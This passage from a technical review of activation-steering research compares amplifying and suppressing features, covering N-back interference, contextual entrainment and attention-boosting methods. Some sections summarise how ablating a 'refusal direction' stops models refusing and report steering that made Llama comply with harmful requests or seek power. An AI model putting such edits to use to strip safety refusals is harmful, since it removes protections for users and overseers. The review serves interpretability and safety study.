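*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examines vectors that change how models describe themselves. When the researchers ablated twelve particular directions from the model, the median share of the vectors' effect that remained was −0.11, a slight reversal. When they ablated twelve random directions instead, the share was 0.99. Random removal therefore does not always suppress a behaviour, and it probably did so in the swaps because those edits were much larger. When the researchers removed the twelve directions from the vectors and left the model alone, about 65% of the effect survived. Most of what the vectors add therefore lies outside the twelve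 directions, but it can't influence the answer unless the model can use those directions.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares edits of the same size. Strongly suppressing several features together produced meaningless placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, while random directions that changed the activations' length and angle by the same amount did so in 6 of 2,400. The random directions often changed the subject but kept the task. For example, most recipes were still recipes. The size of the edit can't explain this difference. The model may have needed the suppressed features to write sensible text, in which case the removal was specific and also broke the model. However, the count covers a particular pattern of placeholders, so it could have missed other kinds of nonsense caused by the random directions.

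Bringing in a concept can also make a model's output less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering meant to add traits and other behaviours had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 when the prompt asked for the behaviour.

### Boosting and suppressing separately

To compare the two edits properly, researchers have to apply each one alone. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, did this with the Big Five personality traits. They ran 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire through Llama 3 8B and used a simple classifier to identify each statement's trait from the activations. They found neurons that responded mainly to one trait and set them to unusually high or low values.

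Boosting the neurons for a chosen trait moved the classifier's answer to that trait and rarely to any other. Suppressing the neurons for the correct trait also changed the answer, but for every answer that moved to the chosen trait, about four moved to other traits. If the answers had spread evenly over the four remaining traits, the ratio would have been three to one, so suppression seems not to have favoured the chosen trait. Combining boosting with suppression worked best.

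This result illustrates why removal alone often fails to produce a wanted answer. When there are several alternatives, weakening the current answer helps all of them. But the test was easy, because the classifier read activations close to the edited ones, and the researchers had edited 30% of the layer's neurons, which they chose using the same 60 statements. When the model itself had to name the trait, the effects were weaker and less consistent, and it often answered "Extraversion" when the target was something else.

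*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compares the two approaches by how much they improve a model's reasoning. On Llama 2 7B, promoting useful units of the activations beat suppressing unhelpful ones on all three tests:

| Test | No steering | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.5 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| COPA | 70.8 | 71.6 | 82.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50.9 | 53.1 | 53.3 |

The paper takes this as evidence that promotion is generally better, and argues that models choose words mainly by promoting the best candidates. However, the advantage is large only on COPA, and it is tiny on WinoGrande. Also, the researchers suppressed the units with the lowest importance scores. These units hardly matter to the task, which is different from pushing towards a wrong answer. It is a bit surprising that suppressing them helped at all, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the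 edit suppressed units that do push towards a wrong answer.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compare adding and removing more fairly in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They tested whether a direction is sufficient for refusal by adding it and checking whether the model refused requests it would normally answer. They tested whether the direction is necessary by ablating it and checking whether the model stopped refusing. They ran the tests separately and counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, so an edit could not score well by producing nonsense.

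The tests build on work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they found one direction in each of 13 chat models that passed both tests. They also found that subtracting this direction generally disturbed harmless text more than ablating it did, which makes sense because subtraction shifts unrelated activations as much as any others.

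Wang and colleagues asked whether one direction is enough for every kind of refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress it. Adding directions should improve both kinds of steering up to that number, but help little beyond it. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

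Refusals triggered by safety training behaved as if they were one-dimensional. A single direction was sufficient and necessary for refusal in both models, and extra directions added little. More than one choice of direction worked, so this doesn't mean there is a unique "refusal direction".

By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control general refusal, where an instruction told the model to turn down every request, however harmless. In Llama, using more directions, up to about three, made refusal easier to induce with at least one method of finding them, but ablating even five was ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also made many responses incoherent. The directions for safety refusals also did little to suppress general refusals, which suggests that the two behaviours depend on different parts of the activation.

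So for general refusal in Llama, removal was harder than bringing the behaviour in, the reverse of what the swaps seemed to show. A possible explanation is that some behaviours need several things to go right at once, while others can come about in several ways. Suppose that a behaviour involves three components, and that an edit has an independent 50% chance of successfully changing each one:

| The behaviour needs | Chance of removing it | Chance of bringing it in |
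|---|---|---|
| All three components | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Any one of the three | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas is more like the first case, because the model has to identify the city, then the state, then the capital, and a mistake at any step can prevent a correct answer. General refusal may be more like the second case, if an instruction to refuse can take effect by several routes. Removing it would require an edit that covers all of those routes. If this is right, the claim that suppression needs coverage fits general refusal better than it fits the experiment Birardi and Paulo based it on.

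This explanation is speculative, and ablation might have failed for other reasons. Wang and colleagues used different kinds of text to find the directions for the two kinds of refusal, so the directions for general refusal may have been worse, and ablating five better ones might have worked. They also tested only two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each setting.

Their coherence check also rules out only severe damage, because the judge accepted incorrect and badly reasoned responses as long as they were understandable and relevant. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that coherence and accuracy under steering correlated at only about 0.30 in two Llama models. A model can therefore still write coherently after an edit has damaged its knowledge or reasoning. To distinguish clean removal from subtler damage, researchers would also need to check whether the edited model still answers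 unrelated questions correctly.

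## Do models go wrong because the target is weak or because other content interferes?

The choice between strengthening a target and weakening its distractors should depend on why the model went wrong. The most direct evidence comes from a memory test where researchers can check both which item a model attended to and what it answered. The results point mainly to interference, but they don't rule out fixing the problem by amplifying the target.

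### A memory test with decoys

In the N-back task, people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Suppose N is 2 and the letters are "r, t, k, r". The letter two places before the last "r" is "t", so the right answer is "no match". The other "r", three places back, is a decoy, or lure. People do worse as N grows, and they often answer "match" when there is a lure.

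Language models also go wrong, which is surprising because the whole sequence of letters stays in the prompt. Since the model never loses the letters, it must go wrong in retrieving or using them. An attention head retrieves information by scoring every earlier position, turning the scores into weights that add up to one, and taking a weighted average of what those positions contain.

One explanation, the precision account, is that attention cannot concentrate on the right position, so some of its weight goes to neighbouring positions. Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* after training one-layer transformers on the task. As N grew, attention became more spread out and accuracy fell. The other explanation, the interference account, is that attention finds the right letter, but the content of other letters mixes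 with it and corrupts the decision. In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found that models hold several items in overlapping representations, and that suppressing some of the letter content improved performance.

These accounts correspond only loosely to a weak target and a strong distractor, because attention that misses the target also takes in more of the target's neighbours. But they predict different activity inside the model when it makes a mistake.

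In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested these predictions on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters with four lures. Each line held a letter and its answer, "m" for a match or "-" for none. The earlier lines always showed the right answers, so mistakes could not build up. Gong compared the model's log-probabilities for "m" and "-", chose a cut-off on 200 sequences and applied it to 1,000 others.

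Median sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures next to the target position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

### Where attention goes when the model is wrong

Gong looked for the heads that matter by running each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter and so had opposite answers. Copying one head's output from the first run into the second shows how much that head contributes to the answer. A single head usually dominated, and at N = 2 it accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

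If the precision account is right, these heads should attend to the wrong place when a model misses a true match. Gong checked the five most important heads in 14 of the models (in GPT-2 Large, the top heads did not attend to the target or its neighbours). In the median model, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target's line on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On roughly half the misses, attention was on the target but the heads' outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. On about a third, the outputs pointed to the right answer, but it was lost in later layers.

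The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was an exception to these medians. Its five heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, perhaps because they matter less in that model. Disabling its top ten heads lowered d′ by less than 0.5, compared with more than 1 in most of the small models, so other heads may have been finding the target. Still, the evidence from attention is weakest for the model most like those in use today.

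Lures also look like a problem for the interference account. When models wrongly called a lure a match, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target 91% to 96% of the time. Gong's explanation is that the heads select by letter rather than by position. They attended to the target about 90% of the time when the model correctly reported a match, but only about 25% of the time when it correctly reported no match. A head that selects for an earlier "r" will find the lure, and the mistake is to treat that "r" as a match. This explanation seems reasonable, but it still means that attention brings in the distractor on these trials.

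To avoid the mistake, the model must distinguish an earlier "r" two places back from one three places back. Gong trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the activation at the current letter to separate matches from lures. Each score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random match above a random lure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Median across models | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
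| Score from the model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Score from the probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Share of the model's lure errors that the probe gets right | 95% | 86% |

The information is therefore there even on most trials where the model falls for the lure. (It is less reliable in the GPT-2 family, where the probe got only 53% to 69% of these errors right at N = 3.)

Gong takes this as support for interference, but it also fits the amplification account. A probe can find information that later layers barely use, either because other content interferes with it or because its signal is weak. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the activations.

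### Sharpening attention or removing distractors

Gong made several edits to all 15 models at N = 2, 3 and 4, excluding two cases where the unedited model was close to guessing. This left 43 combinations of model and N.

One edit sharpened attention by dividing the scores in the top three heads by 0.67 before turning them into weights. A position that had twice the weight of another then had about 2.8 times as much.

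Another edit weakened the distractors' content. Gong averaged the activations for each of the task's 20 letters, which gave 19 directions along which the letters differ. At every layer, the edit moved the activations of each earlier letter except the target halfway to the average across letters along these directions. This preserved information about every item's position but made it harder for the model to distinguish which letter each distractor was.

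| Edit | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of it | +0.46 |
| Apply the same removal along random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

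(The figures for flattening and for removing the target's content cover only N = 2 and 3.)

Removing half of the distractors' content helped in 42 of the 43 cases, mainly by preventing false alarms. These fell from 23% to 9% in the median case, while the share of true matches detected hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, the removal raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the model's 2.42 at N = 2 without it. The benefit tended to be larger in larger models.

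The control with random directions is less informative than it looks. Activations in these models have at least 512 dimensions, so 19 random directions contain very little of the letter content, and removing them changes almost nothing. Removing the target's letter is a better control because it uses the same directions, and it greatly harms performance.

We also can't conclude from this that suppression generally works better than amplification, mainly because the edit has to know which letter is the target. By leaving only that letter clear, the edit does much of the selecting that the model would otherwise have to do. Gong treats the edit as a way to find the cause of the errors, not as a remedy. When Gong repeated a simpler edit from Xiong and colleagues, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers, the median gain was only 0.11. The two edits differ in several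 ways, so we can't tell how much of the larger gain depended on knowing the target.

The comparison with sharpening is also uneven, because sharpening changed three heads while the removal acted at every layer. When Gong applied one setting to every head at once, flattening gave the best d′ in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in 2. This makes it less likely that the first test sharpened too few heads, although changing every head also disturbs the heads' other functions.

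Sharpening attention is a poor test of whether a stronger target would help, because it gives more weight to whichever position already has the most, and on lure trials this is often the lure. It also differs from additive steering, which adds the same vector whatever the heads attend to. A closer test, which Gong does not report, would strengthen the target's letter content along the same 19 directions and leave the distractors alone. Another would increase attention to a chosen part of the prompt, as some methods do for instructions.

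### When would a stronger target work as well?

Gong's first proposition gives a way to work out what the missing experiment might show. It assumes that the model decides by reading a single number from the activation and answering "match" if the number is high enough. This number is the sum of a signal that says whether the target matches, content from the distractors, and other noise. Sensitivity is then

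d′ = (S + B) / √(D + Z)

Here S is how much the signal raises the number on matches compared with non-matches, and B is the same difference caused by the distractors' content. B is negative if distractors push non-matches towards "match", as lures do. D is the variance that distractors add from trial to trial, and Z is the variance from everything else.

Removing a fraction a of the distractors' content multiplies their bias by 1 − a and their variance by its square:

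d′ = (S + (1 − a)B) / √((1 − a)²D + Z)

If B is zero or negative, removal increases the top of the fraction and shrinks the bottom, so d′ rises. For example, let the signal be 3, the distractor bias −1, the distractor variance 3 and the other variance 1:

| Change | Signal | Distractor bias | Distractor variance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Halve the distractors' content | 3 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.89 |
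| Raise the signal by a quarter | 3.75 | −1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| Double the signal | 6 | −1 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Double the signal and the distractors' content | 6 | −2 | 12 | 1.11 |

Doubling the signal works better than halving the distractors' content, and raising the signal by about 59% would work as well as that halving. So even if interference causes the errors, amplification can be the better fix, provided it strengthens the target without changing the distractors.

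Steering that strengthens both the target and the distractors achieves very little. In this example, d′ never exceeds 1.16 however large the boost, because the distractors grow as fast as the target and only the other noise becomes less important. The external-noise test in attention research relies on the same fact.

Ordinary additive steering shifts matches and non-matches by the same amount, so it corrects neither a weak target nor interference from other content. In this calculation, d′ stays at 1.00 while true matches and false alarms both increase.

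The proposition also explains why sharpening might do so little. If a head already puts 90% of its weight on the target, sharpening can at most remove the distractor content that comes through the other 10%, and many other heads bring in distractors too. But this limit is much less restrictive on lure trials, where the heads often put most of their weight on content other than the target.

According to the formula, removing all of the distractors' content should work best, and would raise d′ to 3 in the example, but removing half worked better in the real models. Perhaps complete removal produces activations that later layers handle badly, or perhaps the other letters help the model keep track of position. Gong also did not estimate the four quantities in real models, so we can't use the proposition to determine whether amplification or suppression would work better there.

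### Why a one-layer model is different

The precision account does better in the kind of model it came from. Gong trained 50 transformers for each N from 1 to 6, all with one attention layer and no residual stream. Their average d′ fell from 2.67 to 2.15 as N grew.

Such a model can only output a weighted average of letters, and if the weights are fixed, it cannot tell from that average whether two letters are the same. Suppose "a" counts as 0 and "b" as 1. The matching pairs "aa" and "bb" average 0 and 1, while "ab" and "ba" both average 0.5. Matches and non-matches therefore have the same mean, and no cut-off separates them. When Gong fixed the attention weights of trained models on the current letter and the target, d′ dropped almost to zero. A one-layer model therefore has to compare letters through the attention weights themselves, where all positions compete with one another.

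A second layer and a residual stream remove this limit. The first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly. Two-layer models with learned position codes had a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. Pretrained models have at least six layers, so their errors need another explanation.

Gong concludes that precision limits one-layer models, but the evidence is mixed even for those models. Two alternatives to the usual way of normalising attention improved performance and flattened the decline, which fits the precision account. But how sharply a model separated neighbouring positions did not predict its d′ or lure errors, and sharpening its attention usually made it perform worse.

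### Beyond letters

N-back is an artificial task, but interference also appears elsewhere. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters on retrieving information amid interfering material. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference and showed no sign of levelling off. The effect did not depend on the total length of the input.

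Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, kept a reasoning problem fixed and changed only how the prompt presented it. Averaged over five models, extra problems that resembled the target problem but suggested a different operation or rule lowered accuracy more than less similar ones did. This happened in maths problems and especially in analogy puzzles. Similarity did not matter in puzzles about chains of events, where the names in the question identified the right chain.

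But some of the largest drops came from making the target less clear. Replacing a stated detail with one the model had to infer cut accuracy on the chain puzzles from 91.3% to 54.4%, and shuffling sentences across maths problems cut accuracy on those from 89.5% to 55.1%. Shuffling might also increase interference, since it puts irrelevant sentences between the relevant ones. The inferred detail is a clearer case of a weak target, and removing distractors would presumably help little there.

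Gupta and colleagues also tried steering activations towards the state that clearer prompts produce. On two sets of questions about long documents, this raised F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, by an average of only 0.42 points. Steering towards "less distraction" in general therefore seems to help much less than removing particular distractors.

### Repeating words from the prompt

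A simpler kind of interference appears when a model answers a factual question after reading something irrelevant. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. If "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about where Greece is, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely after it appears in the prompt.

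Without the context, the words usually had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding the context could multiply these by 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Entrainment does not require the text before the word to recur, unlike the copying researchers found earlier.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this picked out 36 heads. These are the average results on questions that they had not used for training:

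| | No distracting context | Distracting context | Distracting context, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Gap | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

The context seems to have helped the right answer slightly, perhaps by showing what kind of answer to give, but it helped the distractor much more. Turning off the heads widened the gap between the two by 5.5 points, about 90% of which came from a fall in the distractor's logit. Without any distracting context, turning them off widened the gap by less than 1 point. The edit therefore resembles gated removal, because it mostly acts when there is a distractor to remove.

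These results seem to show that distractors interfere and that steering helps by suppressing them. However, a logit's zero point is arbitrary, so only the gap between logits is fully reliable. The right answer also ranked first on average in every condition, so for capital cities these figures show a narrower lead rather than mistakes.

Model size also matters. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. When the context was a false answer to the question, the boost to the distractor's logit fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the context was a random word, the boost rose from 0.82 to 1.97. When the context was a true statement on a related subject, the largest model boosted the distractor less than the smallest did, and the right answer more. Larger models therefore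 seem better at both favoring the target and resisting the distractor when the context is meaningful, but more prone to copying words regardless of meaning.

These were older models, and the pattern may not hold generally. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) looks at whole sentences in newer models and finds that entrainment by true statements also fell as models got larger, but entrainment by false ones rose slightly.

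### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of question, ranging from 30 heads for questions about countries' languages to 110 for questions about products' makers. They concluded that the heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, although they noticed some overlap. If they are right, a suppressive edit would need a new search for heads for every kind of distractor, but two later studies disagree with their conclusion.

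Liu and Chu ran separate searches for 16 relations in six models and kept the heads that appeared in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of the total. The table shows averages over the six models. Entrainment is the rise in a sentence's average log-probability per token when it has already appeared in the prompt.

| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with distracting context |
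|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, same number as the shared ones | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads found for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Turning off the shared heads roughly halves entrainment, so they can't be specific to a single relation. Turning off the heads found for each relation nearly eliminates entrainment but harms ordinary recall more.

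Turning off heads restores accuracy much less than it reduces entrainment. The distracting context lowered the models' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points. Turning off the shared heads recovered 3.8 points, and turning off the heads for each relation recovered only 1.4. Much of the remaining loss comes from one model, the base version of Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and hardly recovered whichever set of heads was turned off. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, turning off the shared heads raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.2%, almost the 82.8% it had without context. So entrainment may explain most of the distraction in some models and little of it in others.

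In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested the question more directly by checking how well a set of attention heads found for one relation works on another. Each set contained 80 heads from Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 relations in four families, such as parts of objects and kinds of things. The distractors were true statements, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured success by how much of the right answer's lost lead the edit restored, with 1 meaning all of it.

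Heads found using all the relations together scored 1.46 on average, and heads found for the exact relation scored 1.40. Random heads had no useful effect. Of the 80 general heads, 75 were also found by at least one of the searches for a single relation. Heads found for a single relation still worked best on that relation, and slightly better on relations in the same family than on others. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a shared core plus some more specific heads. The results were much the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

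Turning off the general heads also had fewer side effects than turning off the heads for a single relation. On a separate set of questions without distractors, the right answer was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time before the edit, 84.1% with the general heads off, and 78.5% on average with the heads for a single relation off. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs for recalling that relation. But turning off the general heads did hurt performance when the model had to learn made-up pairings from examples in the prompt, where the right answer was in its top ten 61% of the time, down from 67%.

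The evidence now favours a mostly shared mechanism. Niu and colleagues were right that different relations give different sets of heads, but their method searches for a small set that works, so if several heads do similar jobs, it can select different ones each time. A shared mechanism supports the suppression account. An edit that removes one competitor may not work on another, but researchers can weaken the route by which words in the prompt become likely answers without knowing those words in advance.

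The edit may do more than suppress the distractor. A score above 1 means the edit increased the right answer's lead by more than the distractor had reduced it, so it must do something besides undo the distraction. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced the general heads' outputs at the answer position with those from a run of the same question without the distractor. This restored about 60% of the lost lead, partly by lowering the distractor's logit and partly by raising the right answer's. The distractor may therefore weaken the target as well as compete with it.

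Distraction also seems to happen through more than one route. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) looked for heads that let irrelevant context interfere with an answer, and none of the top 20 were in the entrainment set. Limiting these heads' access to the context reduced interference and mostly preserved the model's ability to use a helpful sentence, such as one that states the answer. Turning off only the entrainment heads would leave this other route in place.

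### Training a model to ignore

*Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) builds suppression into the model by letting each token reduce the attention that later tokens pay to earlier ones. In "x=1; x=3; x=?", the second assignment can mask the first, which is out of date. The mask can only lower attention scores, because letting it raise them made the models worse. Transformers with this change predicted text about as well as standard ones with twice as many attention heads.

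Masking some tokens automatically gives the others, including the target, more weight. The models learned during training which tokens to mask. Someone who steers a trained model has to supply that knowledge, as Gong did by specifying which letter the edit should leave alone.

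## Does it matter how early steering acts?

A model trained to mask tokens stops later tokens from reading a distractor at all. Most steering instead edits information that the model has already gathered, so any distractor has had a chance to affect it. The question of whether selection comes before or after meaning therefore arises for steering too. But an edit to a transformer can be "early" in three separate ways:

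- It can act in a shallow layer, close to the input, or in a deep one, close to the output.
- It can act while the model reads the prompt or while it writes the answer.
- It can change where attention heads look, and so what reaches a position, or it can change the information already in the residual stream there.

Changing what attention heads attend to is the closest to Broadbent's filter, because it controls what gets through. However, Broadbent's filter used only simple features such as pitch, whereas attention heads select by comparing activations, which already carry a lot of meaning by the middle layers. An edit to a shallow layer acts before most of that meaning is computed, but it doesn't necessarily select one source over another. Steering the prompt is more like giving someone instructions before a task. The best match would be an edit that changes attention only in the first few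 layers, which none of the main experiments tests.

### Making a model attend to its instructions

Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, change where heads look. Their method, InstABoost, puts an instruction at the start of the prompt, for instance to answer as if feeling joy. In every layer, it multiplies the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by a number M, usually between 2 and 20, and then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. If the instruction had a total weight of W, its new weight is

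MW / (MW + 1 − W)

With W = 0.1 and M = 10, the instruction's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.53, and the total weight on everything else falls from 0.9 to 0.47. The weights of all the other tokens shrink by the same proportion, as competitors' probabilities do when one logit rises. So this amplifies the target, and the only suppression is the uniform reduction that results.

The researchers tested InstABoost on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the instruction alone and six ways of steering activations in the middle layers, one of which added a random vector. They tuned each method for the highest success rate that kept the text reasonably fluent. These are the success rates in percent:

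| Task | No steering | Random vector | Best other vector | Instruction | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek power or wealth | 16.5 | 25.5 | 58.5 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Express an emotion | 4.3 | 3.3 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0.6 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| Answer factual questions | 59.0 | 53.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Write less toxic text | 4.0 | 31.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 |

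On the tasks where instructions beat vectors, InstABoost averaged 93%, compared with 90% for the instruction alone and 40% for the best vector. The 40% figure is a bit misleading, because the group includes only tasks on which vectors did worse.

The results for emotions are better evidence for amplification than the result for harmful requests, where a random vector did at least as well. The model normally refuses harmful requests, so an edit may only need to disrupt the refusal. For emotions, a random vector did not work, and boosting attention raised success well above the level reached with the instruction alone.

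Fluency also fell much more slowly with InstABoost than with vectors as the strength increased, at least on one set of harmful requests. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that this is because InstABoost only reweights information the model already has, whereas a vector can produce activations unlike any from training. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of acting on attention, because InstABoost had an instruction and the vectors did not. A fairer test would combine each vector with the same instruction.

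### When steering moves attention away from the question

A steering vector can also change where heads look without anyone intending it. To choose where to look, a head computes a query from the current activation and a key from each position it can read. The score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study vectors added to the queries. If the vector is r and its strength is λ, the score for position j changes by

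λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

where kⱼ is the key at that position. As with logits, only the differences between scores matter, so a vector added to the queries does nothing unless it moves attention from some tokens to others.

Moving attention can be harmful because heads usually concentrate on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. If steering raised the score of every tail token by 1 relative to the focus tokens, the focus tokens' share of attention would fall from 80% to about 60%. In practice, stronger steering made such losses more frequent. When one model was steered towards seeking power, its output wrongly stated that a maths problem did not give the price of a pizza.

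The researchers first tried to stop the vectors from moving attention at all by removing from each vector the directions along which keys vary most. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation preserved the model's other abilities but eliminated most of the steering, so the vectors evidently worked by moving attention.

Their solution, called SKOP, removes only the directions that distinguish the keys of focus tokens from those of tail tokens, and only in the 20% of heads most prone to the problem. Steering can then still move attention among the focus tokens. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

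| | No steering | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three target behaviours, average score from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Answers in quotation marks, as steered, after 1,000 tokens | – | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| The same after 16,000 tokens | – | 36.4% | 71.6% |
| Facts retrieved from a text of 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

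Ordinary steering looks especially bad here because the researchers chose the strength that produced the most target behaviour and reused it on the ability tests. A weaker vector would have done less damage. But SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect at that same strength, so drawing attention away from important tokens was mostly a side effect and not how the vectors produced the behaviour.

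This counts against the version of the suppression account in which steering works by making the model neglect the prompt. It doesn't rule out suppression of particular tokens, since SKOP still allows attention to shift from one focus token to another. Luo and colleagues think this shift probably accounts for most of the remaining effect, but they have not tested that directly. They also limit their analysis to query steering. A vector in the residual stream also changes the keys, the information that attention heads pass on and the feedforward steps, so it could work quite differently.

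### Steering four tokens of the prompt

Steering usually adds a vector at every token, including the ones the model writes. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares this with steering only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Steering those four tokens can still affect the answer because later tokens attend to them. The researchers trained each vector together with its strength. They trained separate vectors for the two approaches because a vector that works at every token does not work well at only four.

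The following results are for Qwen2.5-32B. The first column gives the overall AxBench score (out of 2), which combines scores for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The last column gives this score for the model's answers to the arithmetic problems, whose prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens.

| Method | Steering score | General knowledge | Arithmetic | Steering score on arithmetic |
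|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.06 | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at every token | 0.98 | 39.2% | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 1.10 | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.08 |

Across three models and two training methods, steering every token lowered arithmetic accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, while steering four tokens lowered it by 18 to 29. In the two smaller models, however, steering four tokens was not enough to express the concept well after the long arithmetic prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the steering score on these prompts was 0.39 with four tokens steered and 0.70 with every token steered.

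Steering the whole prompt and none of the answer worked badly. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-32B, it scored highest for expressing the concept (1.58, against 1.33 for steering four tokens) but lowest overall (0.88, against 1.16). So the benefit of steering four tokens seems to come from editing so few, and not just from leaving the answer unsteered. The position of the tokens also matters, since steering the last four prompt tokens worked better than steering the first four in all three models.

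*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with such comparisons. Its experiments on Llama used strengths of up to 80 when steering the last prompt token or all output tokens, but only up to 5 for all prompt tokens and 3 for all tokens. A test that used the same strength for each of these choices would mostly measure how much steering each can tolerate.

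Steering every token does have an advantage when the prompt asks the model to avoid the concept. Vectors trained on preferences between answers and applied at full strength to every token resisted such prompts best, while asking for the concept in the prompt was the weakest method. Reducing the vectors to 80% or 50% of their strength did not remove the trade-off between robustness and ability. Four-token steering balanced the two better but was less robust. The robustness of steering every token makes sense because it can counteract a hostile prompt each time the model draws on it, whereas an edit to the prompt has to compete with the hostile prompt for attention.

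Changing the prompt and changing activations are also less distinct than they seem. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as steering with a different strength at each token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that steering chosen positions can make an attention head output exactly what it would have output with extra words in the prompt. The proof requires that some vector can change a position's key without changing the information the head would copy from that position. The steering vector also depends on the activation that produces the query, so the proof doesn't provide one vector that works for the whole answer. Still, it shows that an edit to the residual stream can work by redirecting attention, so routing and content are not always competing explanations.

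### Which layers respond to steering?

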